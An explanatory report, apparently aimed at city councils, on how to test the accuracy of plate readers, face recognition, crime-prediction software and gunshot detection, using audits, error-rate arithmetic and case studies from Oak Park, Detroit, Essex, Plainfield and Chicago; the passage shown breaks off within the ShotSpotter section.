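The Institute for Justice searched news reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers led police to stop, detain or arrest innocent people. Its list has since grown to 37 entries, though one is Roseville's alert count. In nearly two-thirds of the original cases, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake. The institute attributes about a third of the errors to machines and the rest to people.

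In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera read a 7 as a 2. Officers held the driver at gunpoint, set a dog on him and jailed him for several hours. Another Ohio stop, in Jackson Township, happened because police had failed to take a plate off a hot list. Police in Colorado repeatedly stopped three drivers because officers had put the wrong plate number on a hot list. A more accurate camera might have prevented the Toledo stop but would not have prevented the others.

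The cause of a stop can be hard to establish even when the stop is well documented. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a car journalist for days and then detained him and his wife over the Range Rover he was reviewing. The institute attributes the stop to a misread, but 404 Media reports that a California police department had entered the plate as stolen. The institute's split between machine and human error is therefore only approximate.

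These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because most wrongful stops never reach a newspaper or a court. Reports from the civilian oversight board in Oak Park, Illinois, come closer to providing one. The board regularly reported on stops that followed Flock alerts, and in a typical period, police released the driver in a third or more of them because of a data problem. The institute found no other place that publishes such reports regularly. A third is a serious error rate for traffic stops, but it covers only the alerts that officers acted on. Oak Park ended its contract with Flock in August 2025.

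### An acceptance test for plate reads

Cities have little independent testing to rely on. IPVM, a publication that tests security equipment, says Flock blocked it from buying cameras to test and would not respond when asked about collaborating on tests. A city can run its own acceptance test, a trial under its own conditions that the product must pass before the city pays or renews.

Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions* (2026) is a reasonable starting point. It advises buyers to mount competing cameras side by side over the same lanes and test them in glare, darkness, and rain or fog. It also recommends testing a mix of speeds and plate types, and using evaluators who are new to both systems. But its criteria do not include the share of alerts that are correct, and some of them, such as how easily a department can join a nationwide network, favor Flock.

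To measure read accuracy, the city should draw a random sample of reads without the vendor's help, before the system deletes the pictures. Two people then type out each plate from the picture without seeing the software's read, and a third settles any disagreement. The software's read should count as correct only if every character and the issuing state are right. Each vehicle should appear in the sample only once, because a car with a bent plate that passes the camera every day could otherwise add the same error many times.

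The number of reads depends on how precise an answer the city wants. For 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

where p is the expected accuracy and e is the margin of error. To confirm a rate of 95% within two percentage points, the city needs about 456 reads. If 433 of them are correct, the true rate probably lies between 93% and 97%. One person could check that many pictures in a day or two.

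The city also has to set the pass mark before the test. If it requires 95% of the sampled reads to be correct, a system whose true accuracy is exactly 95% will fail about half the time by chance. With a pass mark of 425 correct reads out of 456, that system would pass more than nine times in ten, while a system whose true accuracy is 90% would pass less than one time in 50.

An overall accuracy rate can hide poor performance at night, in bad weather or on plates from other states. In Sedgwick County, Kansas, deputies held a couple at gunpoint after a Flock camera failed to tell a temporary plate from a permanent one. If 50 of the sampled reads were made at night, the margin of error for night reads is about six points either way. A city that wants a two-point margin for each condition needs about 456 reads from each. To get an overall rate, it must then weight each group by its actual share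 of traffic.

Flock Safety states in its policy that it does not send low-confidence reads to users, so a sample of stored reads may leave out the plates that are hardest to read. To find them, staff can record ordinary video at a few cameras for an hour and compare every passing car with the system's records. To measure how often the system misses a listed car, they can also put the plates of some city vehicles on a test hot list and drive those vehicles past the cameras.

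### Testing the alerts

Alerts should be counted separately, and a short pilot may not produce enough of them. At Roseville's pace, a 60-day trial would produce about 117 alerts. If about 29% of them were correct, as in Roseville, the estimate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. That is enough to identify a bad system but too rough to compare two decent ones. A small city should therefore check every alert and keep counting after the trial ends.

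For each alert, the dispatcher should have to record whether the software misread the plate, whether it matched the right number to the wrong vehicle, and whether the agency that listed the car still wanted it. "Unknown" should be a separate answer. The Los Angeles software allowed only one outcome per alert and had a default answer, which made much of the data unusable. Roseville's dispatchers already compare the pictures and call the listing agency, so recording the answers would take little extra time.

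A city can fairly hold the vendor responsible for misreads. The vendor has a good argument for refusing responsibility for stale entries, since police agencies maintain the lists, and a contract that combines the two would invite a dispute over every failure. The city still needs to count both, because if most of its false alerts come from stale entries, it would do more good to spend money on clearing recovered cars from the list faster than on better cameras.

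## Testing the accuracy of face recognition

A face recognition match is harder to check than a plate reader's result, which an officer can compare with the plate. The software only scores how alike two faces are, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the vendor also discloses that cutoff and the number of faces in the database.

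### One face or many

Unlocking a phone is one-to-one matching, and searching a database or watchlist is one-to-many. Police nearly always use one-to-many matching, which is harder because every extra face in the database is another chance of a false match.

Raising the cutoff, known as the match threshold, reduces false matches but makes the software miss more of the people it should find, so testers report two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match.

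The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search arrest photos. Testers searched pictures of 401 extras and police cadets against about 180,000 images, and the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

| Match threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate |
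|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 99.8% accuracy or no false matches, but the software didn't achieve both at the same setting. With no threshold, it ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches. But a search without a threshold always returns candidates, even when the person being searched for isn't in the database, so only the person reviewing the list can prevent a wrong identification.

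### What a small error rate does in a crowd

If 10,000 people walk past a live camera and two are on the watchlist, a system that finds 90% of listed people will produce an average of 1.8 true matches (2 × 0.9). With a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, it will also produce about 10 false ones (9,998 × 0.001). Only about 15% of its alerts will be right, although it handles 99.9% of passers-by correctly.

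The 0.1% is a realistic figure to test. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that the rate should be below that in most operations. Good software can do much better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers the product that Essex Police use. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's 100-point scale, it found 89% of listed people. The laboratory measured false matches with a watchlist of 180,000 and scaled the result down, since the rate falls roughly in proportion to the length of the list. Applied to the same crowd, its estimates give:

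| System | Watchlist | False positive identification rate | True matches | False matches | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | Any | 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| Corsight at 55 | 18,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Corsight at 55 | 1,800 | 1 in 57,000 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 91% |

The software is the same in the last two rows. Police who cut their watchlist to a tenth of its size gain more precision than they would from most software upgrades.

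### What a NIST ranking covers

Vendors most often cite tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Developers send NIST compiled software, which it runs without seeing the code, and it publishes the error rates under the developers' names. NIST (2020) ran its one-to-many test on frontal mugshots, profile views and webcam photos. It described the entries as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) had used 26.6 million fairly well-controlled photos of 12.3 million people. No city could run a test that large, and the results are a good way to rule out weak algorithms.

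NIST now publishes separate one-to-one and one-to-many results as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that accuracy gaps between vendors had narrowed in the one-to-many update. That same month, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the one-to-many test. When the leading algorithms are this close, how a city sets up the product probably matters more than whether its algorithm ranks first or fifth.

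The city may not be buying the algorithm that NIST ranked. British police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's algorithm while newer versions scored better in NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Image quality also differs between testing and police use. The photos in the Cognitec test were sharp and mostly well posed, but police inspectors found users submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

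Database size can matter more than either. British police search about 19 million images, roughly 100 times as many as in the laboratory's test. If errors on different images were independent, the 0.2% false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to nearly 20% at that size. The real rate depends on who is in the database, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.2%. NIST ranks only the software, so its rankings don't measure how well people review the matches.

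Essex's purchase shows how real NIST figures can mislead a careful buyer. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), a document for Essex Police, records that Corsight supplied its 2022 test results during procurement. NIST had found that the software wrongly judged two images to show the same person at a rate of 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for White women, the highest and lowest rates among four groups. The assessment describes the difference of 0.0006, called the "bias differential", as the lowest of any algorithm submitted, but the error was still 2.2 times as common for Black women as for White women.

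Those were also one-to-one rates, measured at a setting that allows about one false match per 1,000 comparisons. Essex's watchlists average 2,000 people. If errors were independent, a live camera at that setting would falsely match about 86% of passers-by, so Essex would obviously not use that setting. The figures were useful evidence about the algorithm, but they could not show how Essex's own system would perform.

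### IntelliVision and Clearview

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against IntelliVision Technologies, which had advertised its face recognition software as free of gender and racial bias and among the most accurate on the market. The agency alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*.

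IntelliVision settled. The final order, one of several federal orders against surveillance vendors, came in January 2025 and limits what the company may claim for 20 years, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* explains. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on the allegations. A council should still treat a claim of "zero bias" as a warning, because a finite test can only show that any difference between groups is too small for it to detect.

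Clearview AI's accuracy test measured the wrong thing for a police buyer. Clearview AI (2019) told prospective customers that an "Independent Review Panel" had rated its software "100% accurate" for all demographic groups. The panel searched the company's 2.8 billion web images for matches to headshots of 834 members of Congress and the California and Texas legislatures. According to BuzzFeed News, the report was part of a pitch to police in North Miami.

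Clearview said it had followed a method that the ACLU had used on another company's software in 2018. The ACLU disagreed. Its lawyer Jacob Snow pointed out in E-Commerce Times that the ACLU had searched for lawmakers in a database of arrest photos, so any match was probably false. Clearview searched a collection from the open web, where there are many photos of politicians. Clearview's chief executive replied that a database over 100,000 times larger made the test harder, according to a copy of the BuzzFeed article in the AI Incident Database.

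He had a point, since a larger database contains more lookalikes. But if the right person was in the database every time, the test could only measure the true positive identification rate. It could not show what happens when police search for someone who isn't there, which is when an innocent lookalike is most likely to come first. According to *Face recognition is far from the sci-fi super tool its sellers claim*, by the government watchdog group POGO, Clearview nevertheless told police in a list of frequently asked questions that they would "almost never get a false positive", a claim the legislators test does not support.

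### From a false match to an arrest in Detroit

Detroit police have arrested at least three innocent people after face recognition searches, all of them Black, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. Officers arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his wife and two children, over a theft of watches from a store. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking. She was heavily pregnant, but the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant, Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports. Three known cases don't give an error rate, because nobody outside the department knows how many other arrests began with a wrong match.

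The cases show how one error can look like two pieces of evidence. The software finds someone who resembles the culprit. Police put that person's photo in a lineup, and the witness picks the photo that looks most like the culprit. The witness seems to confirm the match, but both choices rest on the same resemblance. Phil Mayor, an ACLU of Michigan lawyer, told Michigan Public that police had in effect used a computer "to create a rigged lineup". Better software does not necessarily help, because if the culprit isn't in the database, it may find a closer lookalike.

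In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). Police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a match, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold a lineup. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used a match to get an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU of Michigan. The court can enforce these terms for four years. Other councils could adopt most of them as policy without a lawsuit.

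### The duty to check in Bridges

An English court has ruled that the police must investigate whether face recognition is biased before anyone proves that it is. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over its trial of live face recognition. Britain's equality duty requires public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty before and during its use of the cameras in December 2017 and March 2018, and that the breach was ongoing, the Law Gazette reported.

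South Wales Police had no evidence of bias when its trial began, and the lower court had accepted that. The appeal judges in *Bridges v South Wales Police* thought this put the "cart before the horse", according to slides by a lawyer at the civil rights group Liberty (Goulding, 2021). The public sector equality duty is meant to make public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss, so they can't rely on a lack of evidence if they haven't looked for any.

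The manufacturer of the face recognition software had refused to reveal details that would have allowed testing, citing commercial confidentiality. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, Etherton, Sharp and Singh (2020) thought the refusal might be understandable but held that it did not discharge the police force's own duty, which the force could not delegate. The police had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias, according to a passage quoted in PILA's *England and Wales Court of Appeal finds use of facial recognition technology* (2020).

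The risk of bias alone created the duty to investigate. The judges did not find that the software was biased and had no clear evidence that it was, as Professional Security noted. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a question of whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm. Placing it on the government makes practical sense because, unlike a passer-by in Cardiff, a government buyer can refuse to sign a contract until it gets the data. The ruling doesn't bind American cities, but a council can write the same duty into a surveillance ordinance.

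### What British tests found afterwards

South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then had the National Physical Laboratory test their NEC software. The contract dates from the end of 2021 (National Physical Laboratory, 2023), four years after the first deployment in the Bridges case. Computer Weekly reports that, at a threshold of 0.6, the testers found no significant differences between groups and the software falsely matched one in 6,000 people against a watchlist of 10,000.

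The Cognitec results were much worse. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The figure for White people is based on very few false matches, so the exact ratios between it and the other groups' rates are uncertain, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

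A search of arrest photos can wrongly identify a lookalike in the database, who usually belongs to the same demographic group as the suspect. The laboratory estimated how these errors would be distributed if the people searched for matched the demographic makeup of people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would account for 9% of false top candidates, though they make up about 1% of those arrests.

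The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It also reports a true positive rate above 99% at the setting police use. In the National Physical Laboratory's table, a rate that high corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gap is large. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known of the bias for over a year and had successfully lobbied against a measure to reduce it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only in late November 2025.

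The Home Office's main defense, that trained staff and an investigating officer check every match, has since weakened. According to Bot Mutiny, the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that some did too little checking before acting on one. Inspectors found only a few cases in which overreliance on matches led to inappropriate action. This suggests that human review often works, but it can't make up for an unsuitable setting.

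Essex is the most useful case for a city because researchers tested one vendor's product twice and got very different results. The National Physical Laboratory found that Corsight identified 89% of listed people at a threshold of 55. University of Cambridge researchers, who used 188 actors to replicate a live deployment in February 2025, found that it identified 50.7% at the same threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The laboratory used video from five summer days, when it had asked people not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. Even so, the daily rate ranged from 84% to 93%. Season, street and camera position could explain much of the remaining difference between the two tests, so a city needs results from its own streets.

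The Cambridge team also found that the system correctly identified Black people on the watchlist more often than White people on it, by about 10 in every 100. The difference was in correct matches, and false matches were extremely rare. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, describe the cameras as more likely to "target" Black people, which could suggest false matches. The difference is still unfair, because a wanted White person has a better chance of walking past undetected.

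By February 2026, Essex had scanned 2,586,230 faces in live use and recorded 350 positive alerts and four false ones. The laboratory's estimate for a watchlist of 2,000 would predict about 50 false alerts. That estimate may be too high, because it came from just seven false alerts involving three people. Essex may also not count an alert as false if the operator dismisses it before anyone approaches the person. Live records can't show how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

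After the first of the four errors, in October 2024, Corsight changed the software to reject low-quality watchlist pictures, but the fix failed. In August 2025 the software accepted a picture of only 1.9 kilobytes, which led to another false match. Later that month a third picture, a side view of a missing child, produced a false match with a score of 75, although the laboratory found none above 61.

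Essex paused deployments that August. Its impact assessment links the pause to the false alerts and the Cambridge study, while Essex Police (2026) mention the study. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system it had not tested. The second charge goes too far, because officers had run a two-day trial in July 2024. The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that Corsight has announced 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans. At the earlier rate, that many scans would produce about half a false match on average, so the absence of false matches doesn't show that the software has improved.

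### Whether the best algorithms have closed the gap

The industry replies that bias is a problem of weak algorithms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that NIST identified six suppliers of one-to-many software with "undetectable" differences in false positives. British evidence partly supports this. The Home Office chose IDEMIA software to replace Cognitec's after comparing bidders in its own test environment. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the IDEMIA software has accurate settings with no significant differences between groups.

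A few one-to-many face recognition products may have closed the accuracy gap between demographic groups, but many one-to-one algorithms have not. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that disparities persisted in NIST's September 2026 one-to-one results. A council therefore needs the figures for the specific product it is being offered.

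It also matters which error the vendor is describing. Paravision's *Proven accuracy across the product suite* advertises that its software missed fewer than 0.65% of true matches in every demographic group in NIST's 2024 one-to-one test. Equal miss rates don't imply equal false match rates. At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec's software found 99.2% of Black people and 98.7% of White people, but its false positive rates differed more than a hundredfold. Paravision also claims the lowest worst-case false match rate of any vendor, which is closer to what a council needs to know.

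A test can also find no significant difference between groups just because it was small. The National Physical Laboratory judged Corsight equitable at a threshold of 55, where three people had false matches. At a threshold of 50, ten people had false matches, and the difference between groups was significant. The result at 55 suggests that errors are rare at that threshold, but it is weak evidence that they are spread evenly across groups.

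### What to ask for before the vote

A council can ask for the following documents without any technical staff of its own.

| Document | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Version statement | The exact algorithm version on offer, with NIST's one-to-many results for that version |
| Settings sheet | The match threshold, the number of candidates a search returns, and who can change either |
| Error rates by group | Both identification rates at that threshold and at the city's database size, with the number of people who had false matches |
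| Local test report | Results from the city's own cameras or case images, including the people the system missed |
| Image rules | Minimum picture quality, and proof that the software rejects pictures below it |
| Review procedure | Who checks a match, what training they have, and what other evidence they need before a lineup or an arrest |
| Error log | Known false matches at other customers, their causes and any fixes |

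The local test has to include many people. Essex's two-day trial produced no false matches at a threshold of 45, but a result like that is weak evidence if few people took part. To be 95% confident that the false positive identification rate is below 1 in 1,000, a city needs about 3,000 different unlisted people to pass the camera with no false matches. As in a plate reader test, repeat passes don't count, so a city can't reach 3,000 by sending the same few officers past the camera.

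Vendors may refuse some of these requests by claiming that the information is a trade secret. But they can provide all of the documents without disclosing source code, and an independent laboratory can test the software under a confidentiality agreement, much as NIST tests software without seeing how it works. If a vendor also refuses independent testing, the council should get the refusal in writing before it votes.

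## Testing crime prediction and gunshot detection

If police patrol a block where software forecast crime and none occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have prevented the crime. Gunshot alerts are similarly hard to check. If officers answer one and find nobody, the sound may have been a firework, or the gunman may have driven away. Accuracy figures for both products depend heavily on how evaluators count these cases. One gunshot detector can therefore have a reported accuracy of 97% even though only 9% of its alerts lead to evidence of a gun crime.

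### How software ranks places

The best-known crime prediction software came from PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe a method adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. The software divides a city into squares 150 meters on a side, about the size of a block, and estimates how often crimes happen in each one:

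rate = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θ × ω × e^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's background rate, t is the number of days since each crime, θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades. The software estimates μ, θ and ω from the past year's crime reports.

Suppose a square has a background rate of one burglary per 100 days (μ = 0.01), and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary doubles the estimated rate to 0.02 a day, and a week later the rate has fallen to about 0.015. Even at the peak, the chance of another burglary during a 12-hour shift is about 1%. The software ranks every square by its estimated rate and gives officers the top 20 for their shift, so a square can rank high and still have no burglaries on nearly every shift.

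### How police score people

Some departments have scored people instead of places. The Operation LASER program in Los Angeles gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past handgun arrest, and a violent crime on their record, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added a point. Each police area was supposed to keep a list of at least 12 "Chronic Offenders", chosen by points.

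A score of 20 doesn't correspond to any stated probability, so nobody can check whether it is right. Being on the list can also raise a person's score, because officers look out for people on it and every contact can add points. The inspector general found that areas chose people inconsistently and kept records too poor to evaluate the program. A fair test would compare what later happened to people with high and low scores, using outcomes that police attention doesn't produce, such as being shot.

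Chicago police scored people on their risk of involvement in a shooting. In January 2020, shortly after the police stopped using the scores, the city's inspector general criticized them, partly because they relied on arrests that had not led to convictions.

### What counts as a hit

The hit rate of crime prediction software, meaning the share of its predictions that are followed by a crime, rises if the tester uses larger areas, longer periods or more types of crime. A prediction that covered an entire city for an entire day would nearly always be right, but it would be useless for deciding where to send police.

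The PredPol trial shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In the Southwest Division of the Los Angeles police, the software and a human analyst each marked 20 squares per 12-hour shift, and officers received one of the two maps each day, chosen at random. Mohler and colleagues measured each method's accuracy on days when officers did not have its map. Over 117 such days, the software's squares contained 4.7% of reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars (46 of 986), more than twice the analyst's 2.1%. Random squares would have contained about 1%.

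A vendor could truthfully say that the software predicted twice as much crime as a trained analyst. But those 46 crimes were spread across 4,680 marked squares (117 days × 2 shifts × 20), so about 99% of the squares had no crime. A council could form a very different impression of the product depending on which figure it heard.

Another common measure divides the share of crimes caught by the share of land marked. The software scored 3.5 in Southwest and 85 in Maidstone, an English police district. It caught a larger share of crimes in Maidstone, 9.8%, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Maidstone is more than ten times as large as Southwest, so 20 marked squares cover a much smaller share of it. A vendor that advertises a high score on this measure may have tested its product in a place with a lot of empty land.

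The analyst was also fairly easy to beat. A map marking the squares with the most crimes in the past seven days would have predicted 2.9% of crimes in Southwest, slightly more than the analyst did. The software did better than that map too, but 62% of its squares were still in the same places a month later. This suggests that a free map of the past year's crime might do nearly as well. The trial didn't test this, because it compared the software only with three-day and seven-day maps.

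### Whether the patrols reduced crime

The trial's better-known result is that patrols guided by the software reduced crime by 7.4%. Of the paper's seven authors, two were founders of PredPol, three were advisers to it, and two worked for the police forces in the trial. These ties are a reason to look closely at the result, though the paper discloses them and gives enough detail to check the result.

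The 7.4% comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the marked squares with days when they spent less. Random assignment normally produces strong evidence, but the trial used it only to decide which days had software maps and which had analyst maps. Officers patrolled the squares when they had time to spare, and they probably had more of it on days with less crime, so quiet days may have caused at least some of the extra patrols.

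The direct comparison shows almost no difference. In Foothill Division, the paper lists 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 crimes with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. These counts may omit some shifts, but the trial's own statistical method also gives a difference smaller than its standard error. The results therefore provide little evidence that patrolling the software's squares prevented more crime than patrolling the analyst's. They don't show that patrols are useless, because police patrolled on all of these days.

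An independent trial in Philadelphia had a related problem. Ratcliffe (2020) found less property crime where marked cars patrolled predicted areas, but the experiment lacked statistical power because so few crimes happened in those areas. The areas were very small, which makes a forecast more useful to officers but leaves fewer crimes from which to measure its effect.

### What Los Angeles could not establish

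By 2019, PredPol was available throughout the Los Angeles police department, which used it to predict car theft and theft from cars. The inspector general could not determine whether it worked because two systems that recorded patrol time in the boxes PredPol marked gave different totals. For 2018, one system recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the other recorded 901. In the Harbor area, they recorded 9 hours and 373 hours, respectively.

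The automatic location data also had errors. The most-visited box, with 458 visits in a month, contained a police building, so officers arriving for work may have been counted as patrols. In Operation LASER's zones, up to a third of the recorded patrol time apparently came from cars parked at police facilities.

About 74% of visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. The average visit was about three minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the trial. Even if the 7.4% figure were right, the city could not have assumed it would get the same benefit from such short visits. Citywide, recorded patrol time rose 41% from 2017 to 2018 while vehicle crime fell 3%, but the inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from such figures. Police leaders announced changes to the program seven months after the review, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

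### Plainfield's unused forecasts

The clearest public test of PredPol's crime forecasts comes from Plainfield, New Jersey, where officials say they never used the software to direct patrols. The city agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Officers passed through only 129 of 23,760 predicted locations during the prediction period, and the department says they did so by coincidence. The patrols could therefore hardly have prevented the predicted crimes.

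The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) examined the 23,631 predictions for places that no patrol had visited. Fewer than 100 matched a crime that someone later reported. The Markup counted a match if the right type of crime occurred in the predicted box during the 11-hour, 15-minute shift. Its *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the boxes were enlarged from 500 to 600 feet on a side to allow for imprecise addresses, which added 44% to the area where a crime could count as a match.

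The same records support several very different figures:

| What is measured | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions followed by the predicted type of crime | Under 100 ÷ 23,631 | Under 0.5% |
| The best possible result, if each crime matched one prediction | 336 ÷ 23,631 | 1.4% |
| Reported crimes of the predicted types that the software predicted | 34 ÷ 336 | 10% |
| Predictions followed by any reported crime | Share given by The Markup | 18% |

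The second row matters because Plainfield had only about one crime of the predicted types per day, while the software made 80 predictions per day. Even perfect forecasts would have scored very low by the measure in the first row, unless one crime could count as a success for several predictions. The 10% is a better measure of how well the software located crime, and the 0.5% is a better measure of what an officer following it would have experienced. The 18% is the least useful because it would count a fraud report as a success for a burglary forecast.

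The software did worse on burglaries, anticipating 8 of 116, than on robberies and aggravated assaults, anticipating 20 of 139. The Markup concluded that it did slightly better than picking locations at random, but the published method doesn't include a comparison with randomly placed boxes. The test also covered only reported crimes in one fairly small city. Elgin, a larger city in Illinois, had also complained about the software's forecasts, and the company had warned Elgin's police that the software might not be very effective in places with little crime.

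Geolitica did not answer The Markup's questions about the findings. Its website carried a testimonial from a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery 10 feet from a prediction box and said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The sergeant had retired and could not be reached. A Plainfield captain said he didn't believe the department had used the software much, "if at all", and did not know of the robbery. A prospective buyer might have learned of the captain's doubts by calling the department.

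The journalists could run the test only because they found the predictions on an unprotected server, through a link on the Los Angeles police website, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). A city can test the software without a leak by having the vendor forecast a past year, using only the reports that existed before each shift, and then counting the crimes in the predicted boxes. It should score a simple map of the previous year's crime in the same way, with the same number of boxes. If the simple map does as well, the city has no reason to pay for the forecasts.

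### What became of PredPol

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers, began acquiring some of its intellectual property and moved its customers to ResourceRouter, SoundThinking's own patrol tool. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had bought none of Geolitica's crime prediction code.

The absence of Geolitica's code doesn't show that ResourceRouter makes no predictions, because SoundThinking bought HunchLab, another crime prediction product, in 2018. The Plainfield results also don't show that ResourceRouter's forecasts are bad. A buyer needs to ask which functions produce a forecast and test those.

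Some departments want only the functions other than prediction. Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and they chose the cheapest. Only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance. A city buying that kind of product should check whether the patrol maps show where officers actually went. Los Angeles could not confirm that its maps did.

### How ShotSpotter arrives at 97%

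SoundThinking's claim of 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter rests on audits it commissioned. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) confirmed a rate of 97.63% for 2022, based on about 270,000 alerts. It also found that 0.36% of alerts were false.

Consultants at Edgeworth Economics recalculated the rates from SoundThinking's own count of alerts and log of errors, and checked them against samples of the monthly summaries that customers receive. An error counts only if a customer reports it and SoundThinking reviews the report and agrees. Errors include false alarms, missed gunfire and locations off by more than 25 meters.

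Unreported false alarms could make the measured false alarm rate much too low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts came from fireworks, but police found the fireworks in only four cases and reported those four. The audit would show a false alarm rate of 0.4% when the real rate was 10%, even if all its calculations were correct.

In *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), Edgeworth Analytics considered whether some customers report too little. When it excluded the tenth of customers that reported least, accuracy for 2019 fell only from 97.39% to 96.65%, so a few silent customers do not explain the high figure. But excluding them doesn't help if even diligent customers can rarely tell that an alert was false. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in a critique hosted by Clarkson University, write that the method lacks a reasonable level of scientific rigor, which seems right for the false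 alarm rate in particular.

### What Chicago and New York counted

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers what police found after 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. In 4,556 cases, officers recorded a crime that probably involved a gun. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

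Neither percentage is the share of alerts that were really gunfire. The 4,556 cases include illegal gun possession, so officers may sometimes have found a gun after a false alarm. Probably far more often, someone did fire a gun but left nothing for officers to find. The figure is still useful because it shows how often officers sent to an alert documented a gun crime. Chicago had extended its $33 million contract eight months before the inspector general published these results.

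The New York City Comptroller's audit makes the uncertainty easier to see, because New York police separate alerts they could not confirm from alerts they found to be unfounded. In June 2023 they responded to 940 alerts, of which they confirmed 122 as shootings, dismissed 47 as unfounded and could not resolve 771. The share that was really gunfire depends on those 771:

| Unconfirmed alerts that were gunfire | Total gunfire alerts | Share of 940 |
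|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 13% |
| Half | About 508 | 54% |
| All | 893 | 95% |

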